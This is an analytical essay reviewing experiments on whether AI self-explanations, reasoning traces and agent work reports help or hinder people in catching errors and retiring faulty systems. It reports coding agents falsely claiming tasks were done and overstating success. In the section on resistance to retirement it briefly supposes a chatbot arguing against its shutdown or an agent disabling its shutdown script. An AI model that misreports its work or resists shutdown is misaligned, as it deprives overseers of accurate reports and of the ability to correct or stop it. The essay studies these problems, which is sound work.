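# Do fluent self-explanations make faulty AI systems harder to catch and retire?

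## Self-explanations, and the steps from a fault to retirement

A self-explanation is text in which an AI system gives reasons for an output or an account of what it did. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually include such text by default. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think this is probably because people prefer longer and more detailed responses, and developers tune models on people's preferences. Many other automated systems are opaque, meaning that they give users no reasons, only an output such as a credit score or a fraud flag.

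Fluent self-explanations could make a faulty AI system easier to catch, since readers can check the reasons it gives, or harder to catch, since a wrong answer with good reasons looks much like a right one. Organisations also sometimes keep using systems they know are faulty. Whether a faulty system stays in use longer when it explains itself therefore depends on both whether anyone notices the fault and whether anyone then acts on it.

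Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a program that enters zero years in work whenever an applicant's employment record is missing, so it wrongly refuses people who have just moved from abroad. At one branch, the loan officer's screen shows only "decline" and an 81% risk of default. At another, the program adds a paragraph about a large loan and a short history of steady work. The officer there may open the file, find a nurse with eleven years of service, and realise that something is wrong. Or the officer may find the paragraph sensible, because a colleague would have mentioned the same things, and let the refusal stand. The officer at the first branch has only the number to go on, without an explanation that could raise suspicion or offer reassurance.

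Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system close to the one in the second branch. They trained a set of models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, calculated how far each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the predicted risk, and had a small language model turn the main factors into prose. In the case they audited, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture, and the system put the risk of default at 94%. The prose attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and venture plans, but the calculations showed that age, income and venture plans had all lowered it. The prose also omitted the size of the loan, which had nearly three times the effect of any other factor. This is a single case, so it doesn't establish a failure rate. The fault they found was in the explanation, and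 the score may have been reasonable for a loan equal to a year's income.

### Four kinds of self-explanation

The bank's paragraph is a post-hoc explanation, a justification produced after the answer has been settled. Kim and colleagues point out that such text explains why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its answer. Because it comes first, people tend to read it as a record of how the model reached the answer, but the order alone doesn't show that it is one.

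Most users never see a model's raw reasoning trace. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead. If so, users who think they are reading the model's reasoning are reading a paraphrase that may omit parts of it.

Agents (models that edit files, run commands or operate other software on someone's behalf) also report on their own actions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked an agent to repair missing-table errors in a database. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist before any other program queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command that began with a comment,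 and all the commands it was meant to run did. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 435 work reports and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone.

Agents also misreport other things. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' complaints by subject and counts 679 about what an agent had done, 213 about the state of the computer it was working on, 204 about the tools it had and 52 about the references it cited. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) lists recent model documentation in which Anthropic and OpenAI track false claims of completion or success.

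Work reports are easier to check than the other kinds, because computers log what an agent does and anyone with the logs can compare them with the report. No comparable log exists of why a language model preferred one answer to another.

### Plausible, faithful and right

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress that a model can faithfully explain a wrong answer, or give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

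In the bank example, this difference affects how easily the officer can catch the fault. If the paragraph on the screen reads "the applicant has worked for zero years", it faithfully shows why the system wrongly refused the loan, so the officer has a good chance of spotting the error. If the paragraph dwells on the size of the loan and never mentions the zero, it may well be more convincing, but it hides the cause. Much also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might persuade a layperson while a doctor sees the flaw.

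*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. Researchers therefore use substitutes for it. Pratama and Tseng compared the prose with their calculated factors, and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) applies a similar check to language models that score the loans themselves, treating their rationales as unverified claims. But these substitutes can be inconsistent. In Pratama and Tseng's system, income pushed the risk in its more common direction for only 53% of the applicants they examined, so a general statement that high income lowers risk would be unreliable, whoever wrote it.

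Another test measures whether an explanation helps an outsider predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from the best models corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. Self-explanations evidently carry some information about the models that write them, but this doesn't show that any particular explanation is faithful.

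### From a fault to retirement

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to make organisations give up harmful algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded in at least one place. They found six recurring phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can repeat or come out of order. A shorter sequence is enough for a single faulty system: someone notices an error, someone traces it to the system, the owner corrects the system or rolls it back to an earlier state, and finally the owner retires it (withdraws it for good), though many systems never reach this last step.

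People may fail to notice a fault because they do not know the system exists. Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public learned of it. A written rationale would tell the people affected that a system is in use, provided they get to read it. It can also contain contradictions that reveal an error. Kim and colleagues observed ChatGPT users treating inconsistent statements as a sign of unreliability. The danger arises when the text is coherent, the output is wrong and the reader sees no reason to look further.

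Jordan's government refuses to release the indicators that its algorithm uses to allocate cash assistance, so outside critics cannot properly trace an error to the part of the system that went wrong. An explanation that named the indicators would help them a great deal if it were faithful, but would otherwise lead them to investigate the wrong part. Someone who investigated Pratama and Tseng's case from the prose explanation alone would look into age and venture loans, and would have no reason to ask about loan size.

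Correction and rollback depend on knowing what happened. With a coding agent, the agent's own report is often the main account of its work, and a false "done" leaves the fault in place while the user builds on top of it. Yang and colleagues found that sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. These averages cover only cases in which a user had already objected. False claims that no user challenged could take far more time and effort to sort out.

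By the time retirement comes up, the owner usually knows about the fault, and the argument is about money, blame and what would replace the system. Stored explanations might help critics, since Herrewijnen and colleagues expect them to be useful for auditing and contesting automated decisions. They might equally give the owner a ready answer to every complaint. Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affect whether and how fast an algorithm is abandoned. Whether the system explained itself is not among them, so their cases don't show which side explanations help.

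A system can "resist" retirement in two senses. In the human sense, people keep it because it has persuaded them or because they depend on it. Johnson and colleagues describe owners who met evidence of harm with denial, and algorithms so entangled with other processes that officials had to find a substitute in a hurry. In the machine sense, the system itself speaks or acts against being stopped, as when a chatbot argues against its own shutdown or an agent disables the script that would switch it off. The bank's scoring program can't do anything like this, with or without its paragraph, yet the bank may keep it for a decade because six other programs read its output. Such dependence has nothing to do with fluency, which is a reason to separate it from persuasion as well. Both kinds of resistance can occur together, as when a chatbot's plea moves its users to campaign for it, but people's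 reluctance to drop a system is not evidence that the system itself is resisting.

### Agreement and discrimination

Most experiments on explanations measure only the noticing step, in which a reader sees an output and accepts or rejects it. The table gives the four possible results, with invented counts for 100 right and 100 wrong outputs. Each arrow goes from the count for readers who see no explanation to the count for readers who see one.

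| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Justified acceptance: 60 → 80 | Underreliance: 40 → 20 |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance: 20 → 40 | Caught error: 80 → 60 |

Agreement, the share of all outputs that readers accept, rises from 40% to 60%. Overreliance, the share of wrong outputs that they accept, doubles from 20% to 40%. False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of answers judged correct that are wrong, rises from 20 in 80 (25%) to 40 in 120 (33%). Discrimination is how well readers tell right outputs from wrong ones. Its simplest measure, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, is 40 percentage points in both conditions. The explanation has made these readers accept more outputs without making them better at telling which are right.

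Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, puts this more exactly. Let *H* be the share of right outputs that readers accept and *F* the share of wrong ones, and let *z* convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here *d′* measures discrimination and *c* measures reluctance to accept. In the invented example, *d′* stays at about 1.09 while *c* falls from 0.29 to −0.29. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed this framework for people who must detect an AI system's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to people who take AI advice.

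Agreement alone is a poor guide to whether a reader relied on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a reader may agree with a system because both had reached the same answer. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies in their review collected the reader's own answer before showing the system's.

Readers' overall accuracy can also mislead, and more so the better the system is. If the acceptance rates stay the same but 900 of 1,000 outputs are right, readers without the explanation judge 62% of the outputs correctly (540 justified acceptances and 80 caught errors), and readers with it judge 78% correctly (720 and 60). The explanation raises overall accuracy, but readers catch a quarter fewer of the errors, and caught errors are what start correction and retirement.

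Explanations can help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, though not every study finds this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), people relied more on right and wrong predictions alike, and their accuracy did not improve. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations of law-school admission questions helped people both accept right answers and recover from wrong ones.

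### What a fair test needs

A test of fluency has to compare articulate and opaque systems with comparable faults. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for the noticing step. The experimenters had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, and varied only the text attached to each answer. Plain justifications reduced the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average. The judges' criterion *c* moved towards acceptance and their average *d′* showed no clear change, much as in the invented example.

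In two controls, empty filler presented as an explanation moved the judges slightly towards rejection, and reasoning taken from a different question moved all 14 of them that way. Explanations apparently persuaded the judges because they fitted the answer, since adding text alone did not. An experiment on people would need the same controls before researchers could attribute the effect to fluency.

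Extending such a design to follow systems until they are retired is much harder. The two systems would need similar error rates, similar victims and owners with similar incentives, and other processes would have to depend on them equally. Researchers would also have to time each step separately, because an explanation might slow down noticing a fault but speed up tracing it.

Real cases differ in more than how fluently the systems explain themselves. Johnson and colleagues found that owners gave up stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms used in bureaucratic decisions. This could mean that talkative systems are easier to retire, but it could also be because chatbots make their mistakes in public or because few other processes depend on them. Any collection of known failures also leaves out systems whose faults nobody has noticed. If fluent explanations do hide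 faults, the most persuasive systems are the most likely to be missing from the collection.

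## Readers judging answers they cannot check

People often ask a language model a question because they don't know the answer, so they have little to judge its answer by except the text that comes with it. Several experiments recreate this situation with questions most participants cannot answer and an AI that is wrong far more often than current models.

Kim and colleagues recruited 308 adults in the United States for one experiment. They wrote 32 two-option questions from children's books of strange facts, kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, and gave each participant eight. Each question came with one response from "Theta", a fictional model whose wording came from ChatGPT. Theta was right half the time. Half of its answers had a paragraph of explanation and half had three links to sources, in every combination. To explain a wrong answer, the experimenters asked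 ChatGPT why that answer was correct and used its reply. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's.

| Shown with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Most people get these questions wrong, so a wrong answer from Theta often matched what participants already believed. Some of that 78.2% would have been wrong without any help, but Kim and colleagues didn't record participants' own answers beforehand, so we can't tell how much. Comparing the rows is therefore more informative than looking at any one alone.

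Adding an explanation raised readers' agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance whether the answer is right or wrong, which is fair, although agreement with right answers rose more. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers back to 76.9%, close to its level with neither.

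Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but ignored them. People who open links are probably more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every source a chatbot cites.

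Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, though Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million of the continent's 430 million, or about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. With only three questions involved, other differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

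Explanations had a much larger effect on whether people wanted to know more. When a wrong answer had no explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6% when it included an explanation. This drop may matter more for catching faults than a few points' difference in agreement, since asking a second question is one of the easiest ways for a user to find an error.

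### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

Palod and colleagues used harder problems so that participants would have almost nothing but the explanation to go on. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges and recruited high school graduates, who know the vocabulary but can rarely solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four drawn at random from a larger set. Participants earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

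There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third a summary of the trace by another model, which is close to what users of commercial chatbots get. The fourth read a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and the fifth read one that argued both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | False trust | *d′* |
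|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 55% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 52% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 47% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The derived column is a check on the one before it. Palod and colleagues separately report each group's accuracy *A* and its recall *H*, the share of right answers that it accepted. When half the answers are right, accuracy is the average of *H* and the share of wrong answers rejected, so the share of wrong answers accepted is

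$$F = 1 + H - 2A.$$

For the reasoning trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. The recall figures (61, 76, 65, 75 and 68%, in the order of the table) also differ from the directly reported ones. These discrepancies of about a point matter only because they reverse the order of the first two rows. It is therefore safe to conclude only that readers of a trace accepted wrong answers about as often as readers who saw no explanation.

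False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation. This seems to conflict with the paper's summary, which states that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" over that baseline. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the high baseline in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge. That seems right, since people who saw only an answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, which is close to guessing. Adding the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely raised acceptance of wrong ones, so false trust fell.

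The paper also calls traces and post-hoc explanations persuasive but not informative. By the *d′* values in the table, however, which follow from the reported acceptance rates, every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the trace helped about as much as the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments differed in the criterion *c*, which measures the reader's reluctance to accept an answer. It was −0.18 with the answer alone and −0.19 with arguments for and against, but −0.39 with the trace and −0.42 with the one-sided explanation. People who read both sides got better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming readier to accept them. Palod and colleagues present the two-sided format as the only one that beat the baseline on both right and wrong answers, but their figures show that the summary did too, by smaller margins.

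These results rest on about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group. The 7-point advantage of two-sided arguments over the bare answer has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, and somewhat more after accounting for each person making several judgments. Palod and colleagues would have needed around 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers when people saw a trace is better supported, but its margin of error is about 13 points. The evidence that one-sided explanations make people accept more answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that any format makes them accept fewer wrong ones.

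Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to the explanations' value. They rated 83% of the one-sided post-hoc explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. Reasoning traces, the only text they saw that R1 had produced while working out its answer, got the lowest rating, 56.5%. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. They judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%), since most of those answers were wrong. Readers can evidently take a confusing explanation as a sign that the answer may be wrong, and a tidier summary might remove that sign.

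### Arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided format to peer review, in which an editor weighs a referee's arguments for and against a submission. Si, Goyal and colleagues had already tested the format on fact-checking with 80 crowdworkers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024). Readers of ordinary one-sided explanations worked faster than people with a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but did not make people significantly better at fact-checking than those who used only the search engine.

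Two-sided arguments also make readers doubt more correct answers, a drawback that can be easy to miss in a test where half the answers are wrong. Suppose the acceptance rates from the exam study held for a model that was right 95% of the time. Readers would then judge about 72% of its answers correctly with one-sided explanations and about 67% with two-sided arguments. But they would reject only 42% of the errors with one-sided explanations, compared with 53% with two-sided arguments. A company that measured its users' overall accuracy, or asked them which text they found more helpful, could reasonably choose one-sided explanations even though they let more errors through.

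### Persuasive wording and wrong labels

If readers accept wrong answers because the writing is persuasive, more persuasive writing should lead them to accept more wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some saw only these, while others also read a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

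Accuracy was much the same in all four groups. Only the neutral narrative significantly increased how often people followed the prediction. The mildly persuasive narrative came close to a significant increase, but reliance fell again with the extreme one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off. The extreme narrative also made readers slower to decide. Ordinary explanatory prose, which chatbots produce by default, was apparently enough to increase reliance, and making it more persuasive did not increase reliance further.

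Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive text would lower accuracy, but they found no effect, which counts against the idea that persuasive wording does so on its own. Their finding that reliance rose on both wrong and right predictions is more tentative than the rest because it comes from an exploratory analysis. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been correct. Users of real systems seldom get feedback that quickly, and participants became no more accurate even with it.

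Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations for deliberately wrong conclusions. Their 589 participants rated 20 statements from "definitely false" (1) to "definitely true" (5), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, true or false. Others also saw a reason, which the experimenters generated by having GPT-3, a much older model, complete the phrase "This is false because" or "This is true because".

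A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation to the wrong label shifted belief by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions, increasing the label's effect by a little under half. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly arise because an honest explanation often confirms what a reader already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to change. The experimenters had filtered GPT-3's output for relevance and balanced it for logic, so the explanations were better than the model would have produced unaided, but GPT-3's writing is weak compared with that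 of current models.

Danry and colleagues found that people believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the reason given did not support the verdict than when it did. They found no significant effect of this kind for true headlines wrongly labelled false. Like the participants who noticed the Brazilian population figures, some of these readers could detect a fault in the text without knowing the facts.

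None of these experiments had the controls that Cai and colleagues used with AI judges, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from fluency rather than from extra facts, extra length or the appearance of effort.

### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

The kind of task also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* covers three studies, two of which used visual puzzles where the solver picks the missing panel of a pattern. In the first, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. The 27 participants gave an answer, could revise it after seeing the AI's answer, and could revise again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced a different kind of model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after participants saw the AI's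 answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81.

The other two studies gave separate groups of 20 people different kinds of support, with an AI that was wrong on four of ten questions. They counted a recovery when a participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. On the puzzles, people who read language-model explanations recovered from 16.2% of errors, while people who saw the model's probability for each option recovered from 37.5%. But on questions from the American law school admission test, people who read the explanations recovered from 47.5% of errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They also accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5%.

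Cohen, Feng and Bloch evidently described the same three studies in an earlier abstract, under the name "Persuasion Paradox", where they wrote that explanations of the visual puzzles substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from AI errors. The fuller paper makes a more cautious claim, that recovery on the puzzles did not differ significantly between the kinds of support (*p* = 0.055). With 20 people in each group, the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% could be real or due to chance. The law school result is statistically much clearer, though the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, so at least one of the two is probably an error.

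One suggestion in the paper is that explanations worked better for the law school questions than for the puzzles because readers can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, whereas they have to translate prose about shapes back into a picture. But the two tasks also used different models. ChatGPT-5 explained the law school questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, and for some of those the experimenters had to tell it how many shapes there were. Better explanations from ChatGPT-5 could account for the difference as easily as the verbal format of the questions.

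### When an explanation makes checking cheap

People who read an AI's explanation may be deciding, quite sensibly, whether checking it is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that readers weigh this effort against the ease of accepting the answer. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, the explanation saves no effort and many people will accept the answer without checking. On this view, earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because they used such tasks. For example, counting the calories in a photo of a meal is hardly more work than checking an AI's count for each ingredient.

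In a series of experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that picked the exit. In the first study, some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route to it highlighted. The highlight made no clear difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong exits, in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the route yourself is tedious but following a coloured line is quick. People overrelied more when the route was written out in words ("left, up, right, up") than when it was highlighted. In a further study, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. These results give good reason to doubt that people are simply gullible about explanations.

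In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general theory that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They argue that whether the explanation faithfully reflects the model's workings is largely irrelevant. They compare the good cases to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding a route through a maze. A person who is shown a route can trace it and has to solve the maze only if the route is wrong, whereas a person shown only the exit has to solve the maze or trust the answer.

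Fok and Weld tabulated 29 earlier results on whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of the other 24 cases they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but did equally well without the explanation. The split is clean, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be, because the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification.

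Fok and Weld listed an earlier experiment on logical reasoning among those whose explanations did not let people verify the AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reused that experiment's expert-written explanations for one group, which got 55.5% of the law school questions right. The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. The newer explanations may have been easier to check, and Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree. But without a separate way to measure verifiability, their theory can be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

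Even so, it makes sense of much of the other evidence. People accepted fewer wrong answers or believed fewer false headlines when they could compare two population figures in a paragraph, open a link, or see that a reason didn't support its conclusion. A high school graduate can't check a page of advanced chemistry in any similar way, and with that material the one-sided explanations mostly made people more likely to agree.

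The maze experiments also depended on every wrong answer coming with a visible error, which isn't guaranteed with language models. Whenever the simulated AI chose the wrong exit, its highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed it that way to keep misleading explanations out of the results. Making an explanation easy to check helps only if the error appears in it. In the bank example, "zero years in work" is like the line through the wall, while a paragraph about the size of the loan is like a route that crosses no walls but that the system never took.

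Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, propose a way to measure whether it is. They sort a model's answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and by whether a rater judges it correctly without seeing the justification. They then work out how often raters judge correctly with the justification in each group, and average the four figures with equal weight:

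$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{wrong, missed}} + v_{\text{wrong, caught}} + v_{\text{right, doubted}} + v_{\text{right, accepted}}).$$

A score of 0.5 means raters do no better than chance, and 1 means they are always correct. The equal weights prevent a rater who accepts every answer from scoring well just because the model is usually right.

The raters were mostly three small AI models. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics and found moderate agreement. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when the answers came without a justification and 80.9% when they came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 150 judgments of each kind. The students could evidently solve many of the problems themselves, so their results provide little evidence about readers who can't.

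Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower, with most of the drop on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed a small open model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. At one stage, its justifications on school arithmetic led raters to catch 71.7% of the errors they would otherwise have missed. This fell to 60.2% after a further round of training on people's preferences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes all responses more fluent, which removes the awkwardness that used to help raters spot wrong ones. They did not test this directly, but it would fit the exam study, where the traces that people found unhelpful mostly led to wrong answers.

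Rewriting the justifications in numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language did not reliably help, and on school arithmetic it lowered the scores of all three models tested. Adding outside information did help. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the ones it found false, which raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086.

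## Doctors, patients and proposal reviewers with AI advice

Someone who photographs a mole and asks an app whether it is cancer usually can't check the answer, much like Kim and colleagues' participants with their trivia questions, but a doctor can check at least some of it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how both groups respond to an AI's explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, gives the same main figures as the 2025 draft.

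In the first experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each judged 12 images with and without help from an image classifier, which was right on ten of them. Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4V's paragraph was a post-hoc explanation of the classifier's prediction. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they got the advice.

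| Shown with the prediction | AI was right | AI was wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model paragraph | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The paragraph produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. In every row the loss is between 1.56 and 1.70 times the gain, so the formats seem to differ mainly in how strongly they moved people towards the AI's answer, with little sign that any of them helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The losses are larger than the gains partly because people working alone already got about 70% of the images right, so they had more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to fix.

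GPT-4V rarely invented image features. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by noting that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, and a lay reader cannot know how much weight to give it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a chest X-ray experiment with 85 doctors and medical students, explanations that were themselves correct also misled readers into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

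Three dermatologists rated the explanations in the skin study for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people did about 12 points better with a poor paragraph than with a poor heat map, which suggests that they were not judging the paragraph by its quality. When the AI was wrong, the paragraph also weakened the match between their confidence and their accuracy. Xu and colleagues warn that their prompt may have given GPT-4V an especially confident tone, so a more hesitant explanation might do less harm.

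### The break-even point

Compared with the bare prediction, the paragraph added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If the AI is right with probability *p*, the net effect of adding the paragraph is

$$4.8p - 6.5(1 - p) = 11.3p - 6.5,$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 6.5/11.3, or about 57.5%. Xu and colleagues did not calculate this threshold. It follows from their averages, on the assumption that people would react to right and wrong advice in the same way however often the AI erred. At the study's own accuracy of 83.3%, the formula gives a benefit of 2.9 points, which matches the difference between +7.7 and +4.8 in the table.

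The same arithmetic gives the change in lay people's accuracy, compared with no AI, for a classifier that gets steadily worse.

| AI's accuracy | Bare prediction | With the paragraph | Effect of the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | +5.1 | +8.2 | +3.1 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 | +2.0 |
| 65% | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| 55% | −1.8 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 45% | −4.2 | −5.6 | −1.4 |

The bare prediction stops helping people when the AI's accuracy falls to 62.9%, and the prediction with an explanatory paragraph stops helping at 61.2%. The paragraph itself starts to do harm only after people would already be better off with no AI. A clinic that withdrew the system as soon as it made users worse would therefore see the paragraph as worth having until then, and would keep the version that includes it until accuracy fell slightly further, by less than two percentage points.

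How soon the clinic noticed the decline would depend on how it checked for errors. For every 10 points of accuracy the AI loses, users lose about 3.5 if they see the explanatory paragraph and 2.3 if they see only the prediction. The explanations would therefore make the decline easier to notice if the clinic kept checking diagnoses against biopsies, but harder if it waited for users to object, because users would accept about six or seven more of every 100 wrong predictions. Someone whom the app has wrongly reassured about a melanoma may never have the biopsy that would reveal the mistake.

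Average accuracy can also hide a group of patients for whom the system is already below the threshold. A classifier that is right 90% of the time for four-fifths of patients and 50% of the time for the rest has an overall accuracy of 82%. Its explanations would help most patients but make things worse for the remaining fifth.

The 57.5% threshold is very imprecise. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate the paragraph's extra harm at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. If the benefit is also 4.8 points, the threshold becomes 50%, and it ranges from about 6% to 66% across the confidence interval for the harm alone. The calculation also treats a missed melanoma and a needless trip to the doctor as equally bad. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from people recognising harmless moles, so giving more weight to missed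 cancers could change the threshold considerably.

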